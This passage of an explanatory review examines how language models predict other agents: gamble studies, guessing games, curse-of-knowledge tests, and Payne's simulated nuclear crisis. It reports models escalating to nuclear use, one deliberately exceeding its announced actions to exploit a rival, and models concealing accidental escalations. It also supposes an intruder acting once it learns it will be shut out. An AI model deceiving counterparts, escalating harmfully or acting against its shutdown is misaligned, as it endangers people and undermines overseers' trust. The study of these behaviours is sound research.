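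The researchers asked the models which machine a person would choose, what percentage of people would choose each machine, or which machine "you" choose. They treated the last version as a simulation of a human participant. They also compared immediate answers with those given after step-by-step reasoning. For predictions of one person's choice, the table gives the models' correlations first with what people chose and then with a rule that always picks the higher expected value.

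| Model | People, immediate answer | People, after reasoning | Rule, immediate answer | Rule, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Reasoning brought the predictions much closer to the expected-value rule but only a little closer to people's choices. After reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions departed from the rule on about 3% of the problems. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule, which corresponds to departing from it about a quarter of the time.

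GPT-4o and the rule gave the same answer on 97% of the problems, so they must predict the same people about equally well. GPT-4o's higher correlation with people (0.61, against 0.48 for the rule) probably comes from differently prepared versions of the human data, not from the model having learned something about people that the rule leaves out.

Better predictions were possible because people depart from expected value in regular ways. They tend to gamble on small chances of a gain but play safe when a gain is likely, and they do the reverse with losses. Researchers had already trained fairly simple machine-learning models to predict the choices in this dataset.

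Models that answered immediately were not especially rational. When Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate predictions, the best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes weighed the probabilities properly and sometimes ignored them. In 2026, *Sparks of Rationality* reported a similar weakness in models' own choices. Without reasoning, models often took gambles with an expected value 15% below the sure amount about as frequently as gambles with one 15% above it. The predictions that overestimate people's rationality come from models that reason first, as most leading models now do.

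The study's measure of rationality is narrow. An intruder with r = 0.5 who takes the file server is maximising expected utility, but the choice would count as a departure from the rule under this measure. The gambles show that models treat people as indifferent to risk, which is a stronger assumption than treating them as consistent.

The prompts also pushed the models towards the rule by describing each person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", so a model that predicted people would choose the higher expected value was partly following its instructions. But the rule doesn't always maximise what participants received. According to the prompts, they would get 10% of their winnings as a bonus, and nothing if they lost. An even chance of winning or losing $20 has an expected value of zero but an expected bonus of $1, while a certain $5 gives a bonus of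 only 50 cents. Someone who understood these terms and took the gamble for its larger expected bonus would have looked irrational by the rule.

The study also cannot rule out projection. The version that asked what "you" choose assigned no character, so it came close to measuring the model's default attitude. GPT-4o's choices after reasoning in that version had a correlation of about 0.9 with the rule, much like its predictions for people. Ge and colleagues later found that reasoning models' own choices follow expected value closely, so projection and the assumption that others are rational will often predict the same answer from newer models too.

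One side experiment is hard to reconcile with either view. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices. The model could evidently predict less rational choices, but it did not do so when the prompt mentioned a person.

### Why a wrong prediction can sound right

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the reverse question of what a choice reveals about the person who made it. They adapted a 2017 study by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues, in which participants ranked 47 choices between groups of candies by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a candy called X. The chosen group always contained X. For example, someone who takes X over A and B together seems to like X more than someone who takes X over A alone.

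The standard account of this inference starts with a rule for how people choose, then uses Bayes' theorem to work back to what they value:

P(values | choice) ∝ P(choice | values) × P(values)

The first term on the right is the logit rule introduced earlier, with β = 1. Suppose each candy is worth either 0 or 2 to the chooser, with equal probability. The probability that X is worth 2 rises from 50% to about 69% if the chooser takes X over A, and to about 73% if the chooser takes X over A and B together. Another version of the study used electric shocks instead of candies. Choosing one shock over two is weak evidence about that particular shock, because two are normally worse than one.

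GPT-4 Turbo could not rank all 47 choices at once, so the researchers had each model compare every pair and built a ranking from the results. After reasoning, GPT-4o tended to depart from the rational calculation in the same way people did. Its ranking for the candies correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking and 0.95 with the best-fitting version of the rational calculation. For the shocks, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.74.

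This experiment involves no risk, so it supports only the weaker assumption that people usually choose what they value more. But it helps explain why a model's wrong prediction can be persuasive. People don't always act rationally, but they tend to interpret other people's choices as if they were rational, so they find a model's explanations natural when it makes the same assumption.

In the intruder example, a model might write that the intruder will go for the database because the gamble is worth 50 on average and the files only 40. The arithmetic is correct, but the prediction is wrong if the intruder's r is above 0.24, and an analyst who checks only the arithmetic won't find the error. Comparing the model's past forecasts with what intruders did would test the model better than judging whether its explanation makes sense.

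Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices between gambles, so they could not compare the models' mistakes with people's. They cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they themselves were. If that holds here, human reviewers would catch some of the models' errors but share others.

Training may reinforce models' assumption that people are rational. Liu and colleagues suggest that the edited books and articles in training data contain fewer mistakes than everyday decisions do, and that people who rate a model's answers may reward what they expect of others. They recommend separate models for meeting human expectations and for simulating human behaviour.

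### What models expect in a guessing game

In the two-thirds game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50, so the best guess would be about 33. If everyone worked that out and guessed 33, the best guess would be 22. Repeating this reasoning lowers the best guess to 15 and eventually to zero. A player who understands the game should therefore guess lower against opponents who reason through more steps.

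Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models in October 2025. Each model played 50 times against each type of opponent (humans, other AI models and "AI models like you") and explained its reasoning before guessing. The table gives the median guesses of some models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
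| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classified 21 models as clearly distinguishing between types of opponent. For those models, the typical median guess was 20 against humans and 0 in both other conditions. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, made no distinction or showed an irregular pattern.

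GPT-5 predicted that copies of itself would reason all the way to zero, but that people would stop after a step or two. Simple projection does not easily explain this difference, because a model that attributed its own reasoning to everyone would predict the same play from humans as from copies of itself. However, the prompts named the opponents, which invited the model to distinguish between them, so a weaker form of projection could still occur when the opponents are described less specifically.

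The result also counts against the view that models treat every person as a perfect reasoner. A guess of 20 makes sense if the average will be about 30. In two experiments with about 18 students, the averages were 36.7 and 29.3, so the winning numbers would have been about 24 and 20, both close to the models' typical guess. The models may have learned this from published accounts of this famous game, and those accounts would help little in predicting an unfamiliar opponent.

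The rational-agent assumption fits the models' expectations of other AIs better, but there it led to wrong guesses. If all 28 models had played a single game using their median guesses against other AIs, the average would have been about 7.8 and the winning number about 5.2. The 13 models that guessed zero would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which guessed 5. People may also overestimate how rational AI players are. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people expect AI opponents to play rationally, but the two AI opponents in the study, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50.

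Kim also interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, which the study defines as adjusting one's strategy to the type of opponent. The evidence for this claim is weaker. A model that generally represents computers as better at calculating than people would show the large gap between humans and AIs without having any self-model. Only the difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" bears on how a model represents itself, and it averaged 1.15 points, compared with 15.64 for the difference between humans and AIs. Even that smaller difference might arise because "like you" suggests a more capable opponent. Kim acknowledges that the findings are sensitive to the wording of the prompts.

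*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) recreated 16 human guessing-game experiments with five models from 2024 and concluded that most models see their opponents as more sophisticated than people do. The models other than a small Llama usually guessed lower than the original human players. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models judge people fairly well, because a player who wants to win should guess below the human average. The table compares three models' average guesses with the numbers that would have won.

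| Opponents and fraction of the average | Human average | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one-half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

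Against students, GPT-4o and Claude guessed slightly too low in one case and too high in another. The clearest error was against the conference audience, where all three models guessed much too low. They seem to have expected experts in game theory to play as the theory recommends, which the experts did not do.

The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents. The models guessed too low if the task was to imitate a student, since the right comparison is then the human average, but if the task was to beat the students, their guesses should be compared with the winning number. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models in a later version of the study, which included Claude Sonnet 4, lose by playing "too smart". The 2024 figures support that description for the game against experts but not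 for every game against students.

### Predicting people who make mistakes

People often find it hard to set aside what they know when they judge what someone else will do. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, a girl puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in the room, and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four. Participants then estimate how likely the girl is to look first in each one.

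The girl doesn't know the violin was moved, so she should look in the blue container. Participants gave that only a 59% to 71% chance, depending on what they knew. Knowing the violin's true location raised their estimate for the container it was actually in by 11 percentage points, and there was a further effect of 15 points when that container was also a plausible place to search.

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated the experiment with GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). GPT-5 assigned the blue container a probability of almost exactly 100%, whatever it was told about the violin and however much reasoning it did. The older models made different mistakes. GPT-4o mini assigned the blue container only 12% to 35%, apparently because it was estimating where the violin might be.

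GPT-5's answer is correct for a girl who remembers where she left her violin, but human participants do not give that answer. Yongsatianchot therefore asked the models to predict the average participant's response as well. GPT-5 then gave the blue container 80% to 85%, which allows for only about half as much error as participants made.

GPT-5's reasoning suggests that one cause of its errors was misjudging how large the bias would be in this situation. In 46% to 62% of cases, the reasoning mentioned published research, often with the figure that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Yongsatianchot points out that those studies usually have only two containers. In 15% to 21% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the correct mechanism, which is that participants' own knowledge affects their answers.

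The result fits the rational-agent view, but it also fits projection, because GPT-5's prediction lies between its own answer of 100% and the human figures. Either way, a model can lack a bias and still mispredict people who have it. For example, an intruder who knows they have left traces in a log might leave early because they overestimate the chance that the defenders have noticed. A model that did not account for this tendency would predict that the intruder would stay.

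Other models fail in the opposite direction. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who were present when someone revealed a secret but could not hear or understand it. To account for lucky guesses, each of the 480 scenes had a matching version with a different secret. Across 11 open-weight models, characters revealed secrets they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would produce, and secrets they could not hear 72 points more often. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived.

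GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely made this mistake, with rates of at most 1 and 5.4 points respectively. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene only listed the languages its character knew, but this fell to 3 points when the model reasoned more. The open-weight models were also sensitive to layout. In one case, changing only the format of the scene description raised Gemma 4 31B's rate from 0 to 62 points. These models attributed their own knowledge to the character, which resembles projection more than an assumption of rationality, but their mistakes are no more useful for predicting human mistakes.

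### Whether newer models do better

Nobody appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' prediction test on 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the error on gambles has shrunk. Related results are mixed. Five models in the Rethink Priorities benchmark chose more cautiously for a person than for themselves, so they do not seem to treat people as choosing by expected value.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) entered 20 models in two-thirds games against recorded human guesses. The best models, including GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, won 17% of their games, while GPT-5.4 won 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. This would fit the idea that more reasoning leads to guesses that are too low. But win rates don't show what the models guessed, and Claude Opus 5, another recent model, won 16%.

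The same benchmark tested whether models could predict a person's next move in an economic game after seeing that person's earlier moves. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5's predictions were off by an average of 17.7 points, GPT-4.1's by 18.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 22. Newer models were at best slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1.

The highest-ranked general-purpose models also understated how much people differ. Averaged over nine tasks, their predictions varied only 53% to 70% as much as human responses did. A model would produce too little variety if it treated everyone as the same textbook rational agent, but also if it projected a single attitude onto everyone.

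### Models trained on human choices

If a model assumes people are more rational than they are, developers can try to correct it by training it on records of what people do. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models of the same tasks.

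Much smaller models can match it. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models on the same data. Training raised the typical probability that a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters gave to a participant's actual choice from about 48% to 59%. A version more than twenty times larger did only about one percentage point better.

Training did less to make up for a model's small size on unfamiliar experiments. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 experiments absent from the training data, where larger models had a clear advantage. A developer who trained a small model on laboratory choices would therefore have little reason to trust its predictions about burglars or hackers.

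Researchers also disagree about what these models learn. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that the results may partly reflect the particular dataset, and that this should be checked before crediting Centaur with modelling human thought. For instance, a model might predict a participant's choices from their earlier ones without using the task description. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the task and outcome details with generic wording. The models lost about three-quarters of their gains from training and performed worse than chance, so they had been using more than past choices.

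Oh and Gobet started from models that had not been post-trained, citing a finding by Binz and colleagues that post-training makes models less like people. That finding fits the suspicion that training a model to give good answers distorts how it represents people's decisions. But reasoning does not necessarily have the same effect. Oh and Gobet also describe work by other researchers, who used reinforcement learning to train a model on risky choices and found that its written reasoning helped make its predictions accurate.

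Huang and colleagues found that training on human data improves a model's match to whole populations much more than its predictions of individuals. Centaur reproduced 93% of the variety in human responses and ranked second of the 20 models at matching populations, but eighteenth at predicting individuals. When the researchers trained two other models on a broader set of nearly 650,000 examples, the models' scores improved by 46% to 63% for populations but by only 4% to 12% for individuals. Such training could help a company estimate how a large number of ordinary people would respond to a scam, but it would help much less with predicting the single intruder on the file server, whose attitude to risk may be far from average.

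## The view that models build accurate pictures of particular opponents

On the accurate-picture view, a language model can predict what a particular opponent will do from a description of that opponent and a record of its moves. The most detailed evidence comes from Payne's simulated nuclear crisis of February 2026, in which models forecast a specific opponent's next action more than 600 times. The models also made errors that Payne calls projection, so the games allow a rough comparison of the two views.

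### A forecast before every move

Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, State Alpha and State Beta. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In one scenario, the mining permits for a mineral deposit expired on turn 15, and whoever held more territory then won all of them.

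Both sides moved at the same time, so a model had to forecast its opponent's move before seeing it. The prompt listed the opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and serious breaches of a stated intention stayed on the list longer. Territory shifted towards the side that acted more aggressively, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

The models picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number, which the models never saw, and used these numbers to score the forecasts. The table shows part of the scale.

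| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| Initial diplomatic pressure | 3 |
| Major conventional operations | 80 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Nuclear signalling | 125 |
| Nuclear demonstration | 250 |
| Limited nuclear use | 450 |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 850 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1000 |

The steps on this scale are uneven. A model that expects a diplomatic protest but faces all-out conventional war is wrong by 97 points, about the same error as mistaking a strategic nuclear threat for the next action up, a final nuclear warning (950). Average errors therefore depend heavily on the nuclear turns, and a model whose opponents mostly stay below the nuclear level will look like a good forecaster.

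### How good the forecasts were

| Model | Average error | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne presents the average errors as results for the games without deadlines, but they probably cover the games with deadlines too. An appendix gives the same numbers for the whole tournament, and they are based on about 650 of the 658 forecasts that the two sides made in 21 games.

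The models also described their opponents in different terms. Claude called GPT-5.2's side "systematic bluffers" who kept doing less than they threatened. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude's side would "jump rungs when it suits them" and described Gemini's leader as erratic and far too willing to take risks.

These descriptions mostly fit what the models did. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but when it took an action between 200 and 500 points, it went beyond its announcement 70% of the time. Gemini did what it announced on only half of its turns. GPT-5.2 fits the label of bluffer less well, because its actions matched its announcements 75% of the time. As Claude described, though, its actions fell short of its announcements (about 15% of actions) more often than they exceeded them (10%).

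Each turn, the models also rated how far they could trust the opponent's announcements. Opponents gave Claude and GPT-5.2 the top rating just over half the time and Gemini only 21% of the time, which roughly matches how often each model kept its word. It is not obvious why a model would rate them so differently if it assumed that every opponent shared its own attitudes, or that all opponents were the same rational agent. But the list of past moves marked whether each one matched the announcement, so a model could have produced these ratings by counting the marks.

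Some of the descriptions may also have come from the prompt. Payne told the model leading State Alpha that the rival leader was erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 used almost the same words about Gemini on turn 3, when it had seen very little of Gemini's play. Payne also told the model leading State Beta that it was known for unpredictable behaviour, so the description was likely to come true to some extent. Each model led both states in different games, and Payne found that its style persisted in both roles. The assigned roles therefore can't explain all the differences in behaviour, but they make it hard to say how much a model worked out about its opponent for itself.

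Payne does not compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. That rule could do very well in a long, quiet game. Without the comparison, an average error of 85 points shows that Claude could often predict its opponent's next move, but not whether it understood what the opponent wanted.

The models did not always act on what they had noticed. According to Payne, Claude's rivals failed to adapt to its habit of going further than it had announced, even though the evidence was in their prompts.

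The models also misread accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive and disclosed the change only to that model. This happened 46 times, across 18 of the 21 games. Payne reports that opponents treated these accidents as deliberate, and that no model ever told its rival an escalation had been unintended.

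### When a deadline changed the opponent

Some of the largest errors came in games with deadlines, when GPT-5.2 stopped behaving as its opponents predicted. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and its win rate against the other two models rose from zero to 75%.

| Scenario and turn | Forecast of GPT-5.2's action | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) |
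| Military standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear demonstration (250) | Strategic nuclear threat (850) |
| Threat to the regime, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: all-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

In the last two games, accidents then raised GPT-5.2's action to strategic nuclear war (1000 points). Even without the accidents, Gemini's forecasts would have been at least 600 points too low.

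In the standoff, Claude was about one point short of outright victory. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had not carried out a recent nuclear threat and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. In the first-strike game, Gemini came closer to identifying the danger. It wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

Claude and Gemini seem to have relied too much on GPT-5.2's past moves. A leader who is losing on the last turn gains little from restraint, because there is no later chance to recover. GPT-5.2 made this argument in the mineral race, writing that "there is no future turn to recover". A forecaster who assumed a rational opponent and worked through the rules might well have expected a drastic move. The errors aren't easily explained by Claude and Gemini assuming that GPT-5.2 would play as they did, because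 both played aggressively but expected restraint.

The same problem could arise with the intruder on the file server. Three months of patient behaviour in the logs would be a poor guide to what it will do once it learns that the company is about to shut it out. The intruder's attitude to risk may not have changed, but it no longer has any reason to wait.

Payne chose these cases because they were dramatic, and errors this large were uncommon. Claude's forecasts were too low by 200 points or more about 11 times in the whole tournament. The deadlines also came with different stories, and in some of them the leader faced the destruction of the state, so the time limit may not have caused all of the change in GPT-5.2.

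### Errors that look like projection

Payne's main example of projection comes from turn 7 of a game that GPT-5.2 lost decisively to Claude. Claude had repeatedly escalated further than it announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude either could not foresee how others would interpret its choices or could not control its escalation.

Payne argues that Claude was inconsistent on purpose. Claude's private reasoning in the tournament supports this. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay about the study, quotes a passage in which Claude wrote that its rival probably expected more restraint and that a sudden escalation would exploit the mistake. On Payne's reading, GPT-5.2 gave so much weight to consistency that it could not model an opponent as choosing to be inconsistent, so it treated Claude as sharing its goal but being bad at achieving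 it.

There are other ways to read the remark. Before each forecast, the models had to assess how well the opponent reasoned about its own abilities, so GPT-5.2 was partly answering a question that Payne had asked. Accidents also sometimes made a leader escalate further than it intended. By turn 5 of one game of this type, GPT-5.2 had already seen Claude escalate accidentally.

GPT-5.2 could also see Claude's escalation as deliberate. The comment about jumping rungs when it suited them comes from turn 19 of a game in the same type of scenario. Claude made a very similar criticism of GPT-5.2, writing that its empty threats suggested poor self-awareness, and Payne treats this as an accurate diagnosis. Both models explained puzzling behaviour as a lack of skill, but Payne describes only the model that misjudged its opponent as projecting.

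The average direction of the errors is a better test than individual quotations. In the table, a positive bias means opponents acted more aggressively than the model predicted.

| Model | Own average action, no deadline | Own average action, deadline | Bias in its forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | +43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | −55 |

If models project their own behavior onto opponents, a restrained model should expect too much restraint, and GPT-5.2 did. The size of its bias also roughly fits projection. If GPT-5.2had forecast its own average action every time, its overall bias would have been about +40. About 80 of its 280 forecasts were for the 40-turn game against a copy of itself, where the errors would have roughly cancelled out. About 90 more came in games with deadlines, where its average action was close to its opponents'.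 In the remaining 110 or so, its forecasts would have been nearly 110 points too low.

The same calculation does not work for Claude. In games without a deadline, Claude's average action was 109 points higher than GPT-5.2's, and at least 59 of Claude's roughly 190 forecasts were about GPT-5.2 in those games. If Claude had always forecast its own average, it would have overestimated its opponents by about 35 points or more on average, but it overestimated them by only 6. Gemini, which was about as aggressive as Claude, overestimated its opponents by 55 points, more than its own average action would explain.

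These calculations are rough because Payne gives each model's average action across all its opponents rather than against each one. Claude's bias could also be small because larger errors cancelled out, if it expected too much aggression from GPT-5.2 in the long games and too little at the deadlines. A breakdown of the forecasts by opponent would show whether that happened.

Even GPT-5.2's results do not show that its own restraint shaped its forecasts. On every turn, the model received its forecast before choosing an action and had to explain the choice in light of that forecast. A forecast of a quiet turn gives the model less reason to escalate, so the forecast could have shaped the action instead. Payne notes that under deadlines GPT-5.2's behaviour shifted to match its more aggressive predictions. Projection would produce this match, but so would anticipating danger and preparing for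 it.

Some models faced more difficult opponents than others. Gemini played ten of its fourteen games under a deadline and Claude played six of fourteen, if each model's game against itself counts twice. Games with a deadline had more surprises, which may partly explain Gemini's larger errors. Gemini also had to predict an equally erratic copy of itself.

The average actions also do not measure default attitudes in the sense used here, because every model was playing an assigned leader. President Alpha was cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk, and Premier Beta was dramatic, with a high tolerance. A model that expected its opponent to resemble its assigned leader would be projecting the role, and the averages would not show whether it was doing this or projecting its own attitude.

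With only three models, one could easily fit the projection view by chance. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding, and newer versions have since replaced all three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that the models played only in English.

### Tracking an opponent's habits

Payne's evidence includes the models' own explanations of their forecasts, while *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses only the players' moves. The researchers took records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents, and had four language models play the same opponents.

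A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited in this game. The only way to win consistently is to find a pattern in the opponent's moves. Some of the computer opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's last move. The rest looked for patterns in the player's moves and exploited them.

The researchers then searched for short programs that could predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes programs and tries to improve them based on their scores. The score rewarded accurate predictions and simple code. For each type of player, the researchers studied the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

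All of these programs kept some record of the opponent's habits, but the records differed in detail:

- For people and for GPT OSS 120B, the program tracked how often the opponent had played each move.
- For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it tracked how often each move followed the opponent's previous one.
- For GPT 5.1, it used a table with 27 entries instead of nine, which is enough to take two earlier moves into account.

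Suppose an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors. It plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. But a player who tracks what follows rock will soon notice that it is always paper.

Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on, possibly because it could not use a long history well. No player did much better than chance against the most complex of the fixed-rule opponents.

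None of the programs contained a step in which the player considers what the opponent expects it to do. Wang and colleagues link this to the limited success of both people and models against opponents that were studying them. The absence of this step is a little surprising, since models in the guessing games did reason about other players' reasoning, and Claude wrote in the nuclear crisis about what its rival expected of it. But the search favoured simple programs, so it could have missed reasoning that a model used only occasionally. Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, and the programs leave much of the behaviour unexplained. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about 49%, compared with 33% for a random guess.

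A player can also win without a detailed picture of its opponent. Every program except the one for GPT OSS 120B learned which move tended to work best after each combination of the two players' previous moves, and that is enough to beat a predictable opponent.

This study therefore supports a limited version of the view that models build accurate pictures of particular opponents. Stronger models can learn an opponent's habits quickly, and in this game they did so faster than people. But the computer opponents had no risk preferences and no deadline, and their rules never changed. A model that was good at this game could still make the mistake that Claude and Gemini made with GPT-5.2, whose past behavior no longer predicted what it would do once its incentives had changed.

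### From model opponents to human ones

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to how commentators have used Payne's results. They argue that war games are a way to study human judgement under pressure, including professional habits and beliefs that interviews might never reveal. A game played entirely by language models provides data about language models, so they call it a "category error" to treat it as a guide to how people would fight a nuclear war. They praise the design of Payne's study and accept that it can teach us about what Payne calls machine psychology.

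This objection weakens the case that the models would also form accurate expectations of a human adversary. Every opponent in the crisis was another language model, trained on much of the same kind of text. The models may have predicted each other fairly well because they had learned similar ideas about how a crisis unfolds, which a human adversary might not share. The finding that the models formed different expectations of different opponents still stands, because it is a claim about models.

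Panda and Reddie also suggest that training text could distort a model's picture of governments even if the model neither projects its own preferences onto them nor assumes they are rational. The classic books on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the public record. A model trained on this material could overestimate a real government's willingness to escalate. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and have not tested it.

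Payne does not appear to have published a reply, but he anticipated part of the criticism in the original paper, where he wrote that simulations of this kind are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Leo Keay also argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. In Keay's own simulations, which used specific conflicts and material from military doctrine and human war games, nuclear use usually stayed limited.

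In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) question whether the models' aggression came from the models. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states whose AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. The players found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

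League and Dawson had only three cases with a few runs each, and they say they cannot tell whether the objective, the free-form moves or the models themselves caused the difference. If the objective matters as much as they suspect, Claude's average of 187 points reflects Payne's scenarios as much as it reflects Claude. Comparing such averages with the bias in a model's forecasts would then be a weak test of projection, both for GPT-5.2, whose results seem to fit projection, and for Claude, whose results do not.

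## How to test which view is right

Payne's games could not show whether the models were projecting, because nobody knew the opponents' attitudes to risk or had measured the forecasters' own. An experimenter can avoid both problems by writing the opponents as short computer programs with a fixed attitude to risk and measuring the forecasters' attitudes first. Psychologists use such programs to check their statistical methods, in a procedure called parameter recovery. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of a virtual participant with a learning rate of 0.2. The researcher analyses its choices as if they were a person's and checks that the estimated rate is close to 0.2.

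To test a language model, the experimenter uses it in place of the fitting method. The experimenter shows the model some of the program's choices, has it forecast others, and works out what attitude the forecasts imply.

### Building the test

The test has six steps:

1. In a fresh conversation, measure the model's default attitude. Offer it a 50% chance of 100 against many different sure amounts, several times each, and find the amount at which it switches.
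2. Write target agents that each have a chosen r, discount factor and amount of noise.
3. Show the model a sample of one target's past choices.
4. Ask how likely the target is to take each option in choices the model has not seen.
5. Find the r that best reproduces the forecasts. This is the implied attitude.
6. Score the forecasts against what the target does, and compare the result with the scores of some simple rules.

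A target needs a rule that turns its attitude into choices. One option is a version of quantal response:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(C − S)))

S is the sure amount, C is the gamble's certainty equivalent for this target, and β sets how consistently the target chooses. For a 50% chance of 100, C is 100 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)), so a target with r = 0.2 values the gamble at 42. With β = 0.2, that target chooses the gamble over a sure 37 about 73% of the time. Because this rule compares amounts instead of utilities, it avoids the problem Buchanan and Foster described, in which very cautious targets appear to choose at random.

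The same rule helps to interpret the model's forecasts. As the sure amount rises, the forecast probability of gambling should fall, and the amount at which it passes 50% is the model's estimate of what the gamble is worth to the target. If that amount is 31.5, the implied r is 0.4. A steeper fall means the model predicts more consistent choices. If a model moves all its forecasts closer to 50%, it will seem to predict erratic choices, but the implied r need not change.

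The new choices should differ in kind from the ones the model has seen. If a target with r = 0.2 has so far faced only even odds, the experimenter might ask about a 20% chance of 100, which this target values at about 13. A model can predict when the target will switch from the gamble to a sure amount if it has worked out the target's attitude to risk, but not if it only copies the target's past share of safe choices.

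Probability forecasts need a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they state what they believe. Abels and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. Take the target that gambles 73% of the time when offered 37. A model that estimated the target's r as 0.4, with the right β, would forecast a 25% chance of gambling and score 1.09 on average. That is worse than the 0.69 it would score by answering 50%, which requires no information about the target. The best possible forecast, 73%, would score 0.58.

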